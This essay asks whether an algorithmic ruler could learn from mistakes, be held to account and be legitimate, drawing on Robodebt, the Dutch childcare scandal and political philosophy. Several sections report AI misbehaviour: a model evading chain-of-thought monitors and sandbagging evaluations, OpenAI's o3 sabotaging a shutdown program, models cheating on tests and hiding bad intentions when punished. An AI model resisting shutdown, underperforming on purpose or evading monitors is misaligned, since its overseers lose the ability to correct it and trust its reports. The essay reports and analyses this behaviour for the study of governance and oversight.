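The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument for building politics around the correction of mistakes. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasts piecemeal reform with attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. A government that changes one institution at a time can compare the result with what it expected, but if it changes everything at once, it cannot tell which change did the damage.

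Carrying out the blueprint over many years also requires a strong central power. That power has to discourage complaints, because every large change hurts somebody and it cannot stop for all of them. Popper concludes that even a benevolent dictator will have trouble finding out whether his measures have done what he intended. He therefore thinks Plato was mistaken to ask who should rule, and that people should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much harm, and above all how to remove them without bloodshed. Removing rulers helps a country learn, because new ministers have less reason to defend their predecessors' mistakes.

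Some changes do not work in small steps. In 1967, Sweden had to move all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right at once. Elections are also a poor way to judge individual policies. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) estimated that a dollar spent preparing for disasters prevented about 15 dollars of later damage, but they found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief and not on preparation. Voting like this gives politicians a reason to neglect flood defences.

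### Could a machine learn faster than a parliament?

Popper's case for small steps doesn't require the reformer to be human. Parliaments often handle experiments badly. In 2017 Finland began paying a basic income to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people to see whether they would find more work. A year later the government changed the unemployment rules for other claimants, which made the second year's results hard to interpret, and before it had seen any results it decided not to extend the trial. A machine would have no party to embarrass or manifesto to defend. It could run hundreds of better trials at once, publish what it expected from each, and drop the failures within days.

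To find and correct its own mistakes, an algorithmic ruler would have to leave some places without a policy it expected to work, for comparison, and let people who gained nothing from the policy's success collect the results. Its forecasts would need dates and probabilities, and someone else would have to keep copies so that it could not alter them later. If its forecasts were well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 outcomes it gave an 80% chance should happen. Outsiders would need the raw data and the freedom to publish embarrassing findings, because a ruler that grades its own trials can overlook the same mistake every time. They would also need assurance that it had not made its forecasts come true by force.

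More speed would do little for policies that are slow to show results, such as school reform. If the machine changed tax rates whenever the monthly figures moved, it would often be reacting to random variation, and firms would find it hard to plan.

A machine that met these conditions might well learn about policy better than most parliaments, and far better than Mao did. But it would have to tolerate critics and independent statisticians, whom it could silence at any time. Whether anyone could stop it, or impose a correction it rejected, is a question of accountability.

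### Could it discover that its objective is wrong?

All these trials correct the ruler's methods, not its objective. Suppose an algorithmic ruler has the objective of making people live longer. In half the country's districts, chosen at random, hospitals move dying patients into intensive care. In the other half, most dying patients stay at home with their families, as they had asked to. The patients in the intensive care districts live six weeks longer on average. The trial is faultless, and the ruler extends intensive care to the whole country. Further trials would make the ruler better at prolonging lives in a way that many patients did not want.

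A widow who complained would be saying that longer life had become a bad target, as Goodhart's law would predict, not that the ruler's figures were wrong. No result on the ruler's own measure, length of life, could show that she was right.

The machine might still understand her. A system trained on human writing would have read a great deal about dignity and a good death, and it could probably write a persuasive essay against its own objective. In that sense it could discover the mistake. But the models that cheated in METR's tests suggest that understanding an objection does not give a system a reason to act on it. A ruler with a fixed objective could recognize that its designers had meant something else and still pursue the objective it was given.

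Designers could instead build it to treat its objective as a guess about what people want, as Russell proposes. The widow's complaint would then count as evidence, and the ruler could learn that it had given too much weight to length of life. But it would still weigh the complaint by a rule its designers had given it. If that rule left out the dying because they stop answering surveys, following it more carefully would not reveal the error.

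Human rulers have the same difficulty, since nobody can judge their own values without relying on some of them. They still change their aims at times, after a defeat, an argument or a death in the family, though sometimes for the worse. More often, a society changes its aims because people harmed by the old ones reject them and persuade others. An algorithmic ruler could learn from such people only if it let them organise against it.

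## Could anyone hold an algorithmic ruler to account?

People who think a ruler is wrong can make it change course only if they have some power over it. In a democracy, much of that power takes the form of accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines this as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

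These three parts are often called transparency, answerability and sanction. Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, because a government can publish everything without anyone in particular examining it. An actor that answers questions but risks no consequences is only supplying information. The consequences need not be legal penalties, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Many ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy, but parliament can then put pressure on a minister who refuses it.

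### Four kinds of ruler

| | Transparency | Answerability | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Publishes budgets and releases many documents on request | Ministers face questions from parliament, courts and the press | Voters or parliament can remove it, and courts can overturn its decisions |
| Independent central bank | Publishes minutes and forecasts | Its governor testifies to the legislature | Politicians can choose a new governor or change the bank's mandate |
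| Autocrat | Publishes what he likes | Answers, if at all, to a few powerful supporters | Supporters may depose him, but other people would have to revolt |
| Algorithmic ruler | Could record every decision and let outsiders rerun it | Could answer questions at any hour, though perhaps not with its real reasons | Nobody can impose one in practice |

An institution can be strong in one part of accountability and weak in another. The governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2% target. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, and the governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote several such letters but kept his job. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this kind of oversight works because legislators, with help from their own economists, can judge whether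 a central bank is meeting its target.

Autocrats sometimes have to answer to somebody too. In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership criticised his failures to his face and made him retire, but the Soviet population had no part in it.

An algorithmic ruler could be unusually transparent. Engineers could run a copy of it twice on the same benefit claim, changing only the claimant's nationality, and compare the results, which nobody can do with a minister. But it would not be accountable in Bovens's sense, however fully its decisions were explained, because no human authority reviews or recalls them. People would therefore have to keep a capable machine accountable before it became a ruler, and two democracies found this hard even with simple software.

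### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight. The scheme took the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and treated any difference from what people had reported as a possible overpayment. Suppose a student lived on benefits for 13 fortnights and then earned A$2,000 in each of the other 13. She had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. Averaging gave her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. She then had to prove that she owed nothing, perhaps with payslips from years earlier, or the department would claim a debt.

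Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from 433,000 people, according to Jones's *Fearful and forceless*. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that the welfare agency took A$11,500 from a Melbourne mother's bank account without warning. According to Canberra Daily, the scheme was linked to several suicides.

By early 2017, people who had received the letters were comparing them online, and journalists were covering the story. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that year that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it continued the scheme. A case brought by Victoria Legal Aid forced the government to concede in the Federal Court, in November 2019, that such a debt was unlawful. By then the scheme had run for more than four years. The government began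 refunds in 2020 and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Finding out who was to blame took longer. A royal commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC. In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate them, partly because it could not impose a sanction itself, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports. More than 1,200 people complained. The NACC's inspector then found that its commissioner had engaged in misconduct, because he had declared a conflict of interest over one of the six but stayed involved in the decision, according to Sorensen, in *Mistake or misconduct?*

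In March 2026, after a fresh investigation, the NACC (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The Point (2026) reports that Mark Withnell misled officials preparing a cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. Both had retired, and the NACC found too little admissible evidence for criminal charges. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. In a separate inquiry in 2024, the Public Service Commission found that 12 officials had broken its code of conduct. Some still worked for the government and received penalties such as fines and demotions.

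### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and checks their entitlement later. From 2013 to 2019 its tax authority used a self-learning program to give applications a risk score. Officials examined the highest-scoring ones without knowing why the program had picked them. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that parents without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores.

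The program helped choose whom officials checked, but people decided what happened next. The authority read the law so strictly that parents who could not document a small part of their costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, was one of the bodies that should have corrected the authority, but it supported this reading for years, until October 2019.

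Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented some of the parents, challenged the authority from 2014. The national ombudsman criticised it in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, uncovered much of the rest. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, had warned in 2017 that it was acting wrongly, but her managers did not follow her advice.

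In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election that followed and formed another government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation. The data protection regulator later fined the tax authority millions of euros, money that one part of the state paid to another.

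Of the 69,000 people who applied for redress, the government has recognised more than 43,000 as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). That is over twice the number of families in Sorota's account. All these victims had been assessed by February 2026, and each is entitled to at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). But about 19,000 parents had asked for more to cover losses such as a home or a job, and by March only 3,300 had received it. About 9,000 of the 19,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to use a faster procedure.

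Courts had been ordering the authority to pay penalties when it missed deadlines. In June 2026 the Council of State ruled that decisions on parents' actual losses had stalled completely and that penalties were not speeding them up. A lower court has kept imposing penalties of €50 a day, up to €15,000, because parents would otherwise have no way to enforce a judgment, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*.

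Palmen, now the minister in charge of redress, warned in September 2026 that the government could miss its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the main foundation handling claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that the cabinet sent parliament a bill in October to clarify the steps and deadlines.

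### Would the bodies that forced correction survive?

An algorithmic ruler would control the laws and money that courts, ombudsmen and legal aid depend on. It might weaken them even if silencing people was not its goal. Legal aid, for example, is expensive and each case helps few people directly, so a machine searching for savings could easily cut it.

A better-designed ruler might keep these bodies because they find mistakes efficiently. But they also serve to constrain the ruler, and a machine could treat every tribunal as a useful adviser without being bound by any of them. Carney told the Australian department in his 2017 rulings that its debts were unlawful, but it went on claiming them for more than two years, until it faced a court that it had to obey.

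Defenders of machine rule can reply that people caused both scandals and then delayed the correction. A machine with no career to protect might have reported the error within a month and refunded everyone in the next, but only if it classified the result as an error. Robodebt was meant to save money, and by that measure it seemed to be working as long as people paid what they did not owe.

In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes that an authority independent of the executive supervise how governments use AI. He takes the idea from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary, who wanted a separate branch of government to control the others. The Robodebt royal commission similarly proposed a national body to audit automated decisions, but nearly a year later the government had not set one up. Such a body could restrain a ministry that used AI, but to restrain an algorithmic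 ruler it would need money that the ruler could not cut and people willing and able to carry out its orders.

### When nobody foresaw the decision

Robodebt's officials chose income averaging, and anyone who knew the rule could check the arithmetic. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. People usually hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control it. If a machine changes its own rules as it gains experience, its makers may not be able to predict what it will do, nor its operators to control it. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame either, so society must give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

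Suppose an algorithmic ruler stops repairing bridges in one district because thousands of small signals suggest that people are leaving. The forecast is wrong and a bridge collapses. No programmer wrote a rule about bridges or about that district, and no official approved the decision.

Arguably, the people who chose to put an unpredictable machine in charge could be held responsible for what it does. The law in many countries already makes the owner of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, even if the owner was careful. A similar rule for AI would compensate victims and make developers more cautious. It would work less well for an AI ruler that stayed in power for 40 years, since the people who installed it might be dead by then.

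Large organisations also make decisions that nobody can trace to one person. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation liable, blame its head, blame any member, or judge each person's own contribution. Dutch ministers resigned over files they had never handled. A minister could answer for a learning machine in the same way, as long as the minister could overrule it.

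With an algorithmic ruler, no official would be in that position. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, suggests that the system itself may hold the power when it acts on what it has learned, at a speed and scale its makers can't effectively control. Punishing its makers would then mean punishing people who no longer govern. The responsibility gap is partly a political choice, because a state creates it by leaving nobody in charge of the machine.

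### How far people can read a machine's reasons in 2026

To judge a decision, a forum needs to know why the ruler made it. Asking the machine may not help. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the total while others worked out the last digit. When asked how it did the sum, the model instead described carrying the one. The researchers could trace this sum inside the network, but Rost notes that such methods mostly identify individual features and do not yet explain whole decisions.

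Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary language before they answer. People or other programs can read it for signs of cheating. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without getting caught when testers told it to. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

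These findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text, and says the model breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. So the model with the best results on the company's own tests of behavior was also harder to check. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts were more worried about the precedent. Astra reportedly uses a design called a looped transformer, which repeats some internal calculations before producing each word and so allows a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts fear that other companies will take this further, until people cannot read any of a model's reasoning.

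Investigators can't read a minister's mind either, so they rely on emails, drafts and witnesses who contradict one another. The NACC collected evidence from more than 40 people about Robodebt. A machine that did the work of a whole department might leave no such witnesses. Investigators could instead test copies of it on thousands of invented cases, but Astra's ability to underperform undetected suggests they could not always trust the results.

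### When the checks fail together

Rost asks what would happen if a machine far more capable than any human institution held a limited office, such as monitoring a treaty. Humans could override it under the constitution and would have to renew its mandate regularly. Rost also assumes the machine tries to do its job. He applies six tests.

| Test | What it asks | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the machine justify its authority to the people under it? | Structural failure that requires new political theory |
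| Non-domination | Can people contest and control what it does? | Structural failure that requires new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | Could government carry on if the machine failed? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
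| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is open to dispute |

A structural failure, in Rost's sense, comes from the gap in ability, not from a particular design. Subsidiarity fails because a machine that monitors treaties well will seem the obvious choice for the next job. A legislature might have good reasons for handing over each task and still end up with little to do. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system.

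Rost's most important claim is that checks which normally fail separately would fail together. Suppose a court, an auditor and a parliamentary committee each independently miss 20% of a government's serious mistakes. All three would miss only eight mistakes in 1,000. If all three need the same software to evaluate a machine's decisions, and that software overlooks 20% of serious mistakes, they could all miss the same 200. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination similarly all depend on people being able to evaluate the machine for themselves.

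Rost takes his tests from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can follow the reasons they are given, so a superhuman ruler may seem bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on these tests. That shows that not everything fails them, but any ruler much more intelligent than its subjects still might.

People can also judge some decisions without understanding how the ruler reached them. They know whether they can afford food, and a mathematician can check a proof she could never have found. Rost answers that a highly capable machine could influence the figures people use to judge it, and that nobody could easily tell what would have happened without it. Independent statisticians and comparisons between regions would help. His argument is strongest for decisions whose results are slow to appear or disputed, such as school reform.

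Parliament could also sanction the machine even if no member understood it, for example by granting a mandate that lapses every year unless renewed. This sanction would fail only if the machine could get round it, and Rost himself considers sanctions the easiest part of accountability to preserve. But a parliament that could not judge the machine's work might dismiss a good machine or keep a bad one.

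Rost assumes a single machine. He concedes that several machines with different objectives might check one another, and that this might change his conclusions, especially on resilience and non-domination. A rule could block any decision on which two machines disagreed, so people could benefit from a dispute without understanding it. But this would help only if the machines made different mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. Machines meant to check each other could also learn to cooperate, and people might not notice.

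### Can anyone punish a machine?

Punishing an official can stop him from doing more harm, discourage others, change his behaviour and show victims that the state takes their suffering seriously. Switching a machine off prevents further harm at least as well as dismissing a minister. Retraining might change a machine's behaviour better than any prison could change an official's, because engineers could correct every copy at once. But they would have to find the fault first, and Rogero reports that models punished for revealing bad intentions can learn to hide them.

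Deterrence is harder. A threat to switch a machine off would influence it only if its objective gave it a reason to keep running, and that reason could also lead it to conceal mistakes or resist being switched off. A machine unaffected by such threats would be safer, but only the people who built or ran it could then be deterred. Fines and prison sentences would still work on them, provided they could control what the machine did.

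Switching off an algorithmic ruler could also hurt its subjects more than the ruler. When voters dismiss a government, civil servants keep paying pensions. If the machine had replaced the civil servants, people might tolerate a great deal of bad government to keep their pensions coming. A threat to switch it off would be credible only if a second system, or enough trained people, could take over within days.

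A woman who lost her savings to Robodebt might want the money back, an explanation and somebody to face the consequences. A machine could provide the refund and the explanation faster than Australia did, but she probably wouldn't feel that updating its software had made anybody face the consequences.

### Why corrigibility becomes a constitutional matter

Corrigibility is an AI system's acceptance of correction, replacement or shutdown by humans. It is mainly an engineering problem in a chatbot, but in a system that governs it serves the same purpose as a term limit. If machines had replaced the soldiers and clerks who would obey the winner of an election, the rule that the old ruler must step down would have to be built into the governing system or its hardware.

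Rost considers three ways to keep a highly capable system open to correction. Developers could make it value being corrected, but they do not know how to do that reliably. They could build barriers it cannot get round, but nobody has shown that such barriers would work. Or they could keep it too weak to resist, but then it would lack the ability that was the reason for giving it power. Rost adds that a machine might choose to accept correction to keep people's trust. It could also stop doing so if that trust were no longer useful.

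An AI model has already resisted shutdown in a small test. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model some mathematics problems and warned it that a program might shut it down before it finished. In 7 of 100 runs o3 sabotaged the program, although Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial and newer models may behave better, but under a constitution a machine ruler would have to allow shutdown every time.

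A constitution would also have to specify who could switch the machine off or change its objective. If the president alone could do so, the machine would serve the president. Suppose instead that nine independent officials held keys. If any one of them could stop the machine, a single bribe could shut down the government. If all nine had to agree, a single bribe could keep a dangerous machine running. If five had to agree, a plotter would have to win over five officials to force a shutdown or to block one. Changing the objective could require more keys than stopping the machine, because whoever changes it gains power over everyone else.

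The Roman Republic also tried to give one ruler great power for a short time. In an emergency it could appoint a dictator, who had to step down within six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus defeated an invading army in 458 BC and resigned on the sixteenth day. The arrangement lasted for centuries, but in 82 BC Sulla, whose army had just captured Rome, took the office without a time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar took it for life. The law had depended on the willingness of generals and soldiers to obey it.

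If people did build a machine that always accepted correction, whoever could correct it would hold final power, and the machine's power would only be delegated. But they could lose that final power in practice without any change in the law. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, although the power formally remains. People who had followed a machine's advice for 50 years might be just as unlikely to overrule it, particularly if nobody alive remembered how to govern without it.

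## If it governed well, would its rule still be domination?

Suppose an algorithmic ruler is benevolent, knows what it needs to know and corrects its mistakes within weeks. No one secretly directs it. Hospitals improve, wages rise, and nobody goes to prison for criticising the government. People still cannot remove the machine, although few want to. Anyone who objects to its rule cannot point to bad results and has to argue that the machine lacks legitimacy, the right to rule as distinct from the ability, or that the people under it are not free.

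### Danaher's argument from opacity

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), builds on an argument that Estlund made about epistocracy. It runs as follows:

1. We should judge whether public decisions are legitimate by outcomes, such as less crime or better health, that are good whatever procedure produced them.
2. In any society, some people know more than others about these outcomes and how to reach them.
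3. If so, public decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Legitimacy is therefore more likely when a knowledgeable elite governs.

Estlund does not accept this conclusion. He sets out the argument as a warning to people who judge governments only by results. Danaher adds that the elite need not be a fixed group of generally clever people, since knowing more about one kind of decision is enough. People could favour a computer system for the same reason. His own argument concerns what they would lose:

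1. A legitimate way of making decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

The demand for understanding arises because states use force. Danaher argues that if a program selects a man for a tax audit, the state must do more than tell him that the program picks likely tax evaders. To treat him as a moral equal, it must let him examine and dispute the factors the program used, though he need not understand every line of code.

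Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses to show how people lose that understanding. A program assigns each new item to wherever there is shelf space, so a novel may end up beside a frying pan. This reduces waste, and the workers know what the system is for, but they could not find anything without the program's directions. He fears that people could lose their understanding of government in the same way, as it adopts useful systems one by one. Designers could try to keep such systems understandable, but it is hard to interpret what a trained program has learned, companies and agencies often keep their systems secret, and each program interacts with many others.

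Human review is only a partial remedy, because judges and citizens would need experts to explain the algorithms, which brings back rule by an educated elite. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk similarly argues that explanations and transparency can leave people dependent on others, and looks for ways to help the public scrutinise power. Giving every citizen an AI assistant might not help either. Danaher cites chess teams that paired a person with a computer, where top players could be at a disadvantage because they overruled the computer too often.

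Danaher does not conclude that governments should give up algorithms. He thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, and he accepts that algorithms can catch more tax evasion and may be less biased than officials. He weighs the loss of participation and understanding against these benefits. He was also writing about systems built into existing governments, not machines that take control. His argument is stronger against an algorithmic ruler, which would leave people no part in decisions, but a very good ruler would also bring greater benefits.

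### Volkov's reply

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate the public's rights or its obligations to the public. English juries, for example, give no reasons for their verdicts, but few people think this makes the verdicts illegitimate, because defendants have a public trial and can appeal. A secret tribunal that gives no reasons is different, because it denies people the chance to defend themselves.

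Volkov adds that these rights and obligations do not seem to bind algorithmic decision-makers in the relevant sense. A flood that destroys a house violates nobody's rights, because a flood has no duties. If a machine cannot owe anyone an explanation, it does no wrong by failing to give one. Volkov concludes only that critics of rule by algorithms need new arguments, not that such rule is legitimate.

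The point about opacity is convincing, but the point about machines helps an algorithmic ruler less than it seems to. If a town jailed whoever stood nearest to a falling rock, it would violate the prisoners' rights even though rocks have no duties, because the townspeople chose the method and built the jail. Similarly, whoever installs a machine ruler or carries out its orders could owe people an explanation. Volkov's argument is strongest in a country where the founders have died and machines do the enforcing, because no human is left to owe anyone anything. But it would be odd if removing the last person who could answer for a government made that government harder to criticise.

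The part of Danaher's argument that remains is mostly its demand for participation. A machine could explain every decision clearly enough for a 12-year-old to follow, yet let no one change anything. That would solve the problem of opacity but still leave people without a say. Sætra would at least leave them in charge of society's basic values, but an algorithmic ruler need not. Danaher's argument therefore needs a reason why people should have a say even when their participation would make the results worse.

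### The slave with a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers such a reason in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave might have a kind master who lets her work where she likes, keep her wages and marry whom she chooses, and who never gives her an order. Pettit rejects the view that freedom is just the absence of interference, which would make her free for as long as his kindness lasts. Her master could sell her tomorrow without asking anyone, so she does as she likes only with his permission, and she would be wise to keep him in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination because she is subject to a power that could interfere with her at will, whether or not it does.

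In a 2016 talk published by IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher explains how the philosopher Christian List distinguishes the two ideas of freedom. Freedom as non-interference typically concerns only what happens in the actual world. Freedom as non-domination also concerns what would happen in other possible worlds, such as one in which the master runs up debts or takes a dislike to the slave. Only arbitrary interference counts against this second kind of freedom, so a fair law against theft does not reduce it.

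American colonists had a similar complaint about the British Parliament. In March 1766 Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, which had taxed the colonies' newspapers and legal documents, but it also declared that it could make laws for the colonies "in all cases whatsoever", so it kept the power to impose another tax. Ten years later the Declaration of Independence listed that claim among the colonists' grievances.

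People under a benevolent machine would be in much the same position. They would keep their pensions and their free press because the machine let them, and they would have no remedy if it stopped. But a machine has no moods, so they would gain nothing by flattering it, and none of them would have power over the others. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit suggests that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and can blame bad luck rather than somebody's ill will when a decision goes against them. Both might be easier for the subjects of an impartial machine than for an unpopular minority in a democracy.

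Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On this view, if a machine were almost certain never to interfere without good reason, its subjects would lose very little freedom. Pettit replies that a slave could then free herself by flattery, since a flattered master is less likely to interfere, yet she would still seem to be a slave. His reply is weaker against a machine whose good behaviour does not depend on its subjects pleasing it.

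Whether such a ruler dominates people also depends much on what makes interference arbitrary. In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary if nothing forced the powerful party to follow the interests and ideas of the people affected. A machine built so that it had to follow them might not dominate anyone. By 2012 his test was whether the people affected control the interference, and an algorithmic ruler fails that test however well its engineers design it. The later version fits the example of the master and slave better. If a drug made the master incapable of unkindness, the slave would be safe, but the master would still decide where she lived.

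### A master or a law?

Some people doubt that a machine has a will of its own, as even a drugged master does. Pettit holds that only agents can dominate, so a mountain that stops a woman from reaching the next valley does not dominate her. If an AI system only follows rules, living under it might be like living under the laws of a well-run country, or even with the weather.

On Lazar's test, roughly, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under someone else's effective control. A need not be conscious. Software that applies a fixed tax table fails this test, and the power belongs to the people who put the table in place. A supercomputer that learned its own tax policy would probably pass.

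A machine that "cannot deviate from its rules" might have a rule for every case, as a tax table does. Nobody could run a whole state this way, because nobody can write rules in advance for every pandemic and every bridge. Or the machine's only unbreakable rule might be its objective, such as making people healthier and better off. It would then have to settle every trade-off the objective left open, such as whether to fund roads or clinics. Like the drugged master, it could not turn cruel, but it would have so much discretion that it would resemble a master more than a law.

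A supercomputer's rule could resemble law and still be domination. For Pettit, law avoids domination only if the people under it share control of it. Parliament's acts for the colonies were laws, but the colonists did not share control of them. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on resistance from inside the government. A ruler that had replaced its officials would not face that resistance.

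If domination requires a will in the full human sense, a machine may be unable to dominate anyone, just as it may be unable to owe anyone an explanation. But its subjects would have no more control over it than a slave has over her master.

### Knowing better and being in charge

As Rost explains, the "expert/boss fallacy" is Estlund's name for the assumption that people who know better therefore have authority over others. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) give an example in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. Suppose you are an excellent investor, while your friend spends impulsively and makes risky investments. You would manage his money better than he does, but that does not entitle you to manage it.

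In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that a ruler's claim to authority must be acceptable to all reasonable people. Some of them could reject rule by the well educated, for instance, because educated people might also tend to have biases that nobody has identified. People could object to a machine for a similar reason, since its training may have left it with tendencies that no test has found.

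Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would. His view leaves a little room for machine rule, because objections based on suspicion would fail if no reasonable person could deny the machine's superiority, as nobody denies that computers play better chess. But citizens, unlike chess players, do not agree on what counts as success.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives expertise more weight. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that authority exists to serve the people subject to it. The normal way to justify authority over someone is to show that she would act better on the reasons she already has by following the authority's instructions than by judging for herself. The instructions must also reflect those reasons, so a ruler cannot use its authority for its own purposes.

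Suppose a skier judges correctly whether a slope is safe 90% of the time, while an avalanche bulletin is right 97% of the time. She already has a reason to avoid avalanches. She misjudges 3 slopes in 100 if she always follows the bulletin, but 10 in 100 if she overrules it whenever she disagrees, because she is then just following her own judgement. Raz concludes that an authority's instructions should replace a person's own assessment rather than be weighed alongside it.

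Raz's account seems to favour a benevolent machine. People already have reasons to support hospitals, avoid spreading disease and pay their share of tax, and a capable machine could help them do these things better. But Raz limits authority in ways that would restrict even a very capable ruler. Authority varies with the person and the subject, so a pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to a regulator about drugs she understands better than it does. Raz also excludes matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry, which most people would rather choose themselves even if a computer would choose slightly better.

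In a 2006 article, Raz added that people must be able to form trustworthy beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. A machine's subjects would need good evidence that it served them well, including some from sources other than the machine, but they would not have to understand its reasoning.

Raz's theory therefore supports an algorithmic ruler only where making the right law matters more than people deciding for themselves. Setting a safe level of lead in drinking water is mostly a matter of getting the answer right. But people may need to decide for themselves what schools teach children about their country's past, even if they decide less well than the algorithm would.

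### Accurate, popular and entitled to rule

Stone and Mittelstadt think writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, fairness, efficiency or expertise. The other qualities mostly concern how someone uses power, while legitimacy concerns why that person, and not somebody else, should have it. A clever passer-by may set bail more accurately than a magistrate would, but has no right to set it.

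Public acceptance is a separate matter. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes a sociological approach, in which legitimacy depends on whether people recognise a government as reasoned, answerable and the work of identifiable authors. Without these, it warns, even correct decisions look arbitrary, and the result is "governance by no one". This may well explain when people accept a government, but Stone and Mittelstadt point out that beliefs about legitimacy can be wrong, as when the public thought well of Enron before its misconduct came to light. People also become reluctant to question institutions that are part of their daily lives. An algorithmic ruler that had paid everyone's pension for 30 years would probably be popular, but perhaps mainly because people were used to it.

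Consent could instead give a ruler the right to govern, but it must be informed and voluntary, and people who can escape a government only by emigrating have little choice. Another possible basis is public reason, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a constitution's essentials must rest on reasons no reasonable citizen would reject. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, by Reuben Binns, argues that we cannot expect people to abide by an algorithm's results if they might reasonably not endorse the standards behind them. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that such reasons are too general to settle many practical questions, such as how many harmless defendants a court should detain to avoid releasing one who is dangerous.

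They see more promise in democratic authorisation, which gives every citizen equal influence over collective decisions. This prevents some citizens from deciding for the rest, though it does not guarantee better decisions. An algorithmic ruler could have this authorisation at first if people voted to install it, but those who came of age afterwards would have had no influence and no means of getting any.

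Lazar gives an example in which it mattered who made the decision, whatever its merits. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Google and Apple chose a decentralised system for contact-tracing apps on their phones. It protected privacy but could not support health authorities' manual tracing. Lazar leaves open whether the companies struck the right balance, but he objects that they decided for everyone when the choice belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

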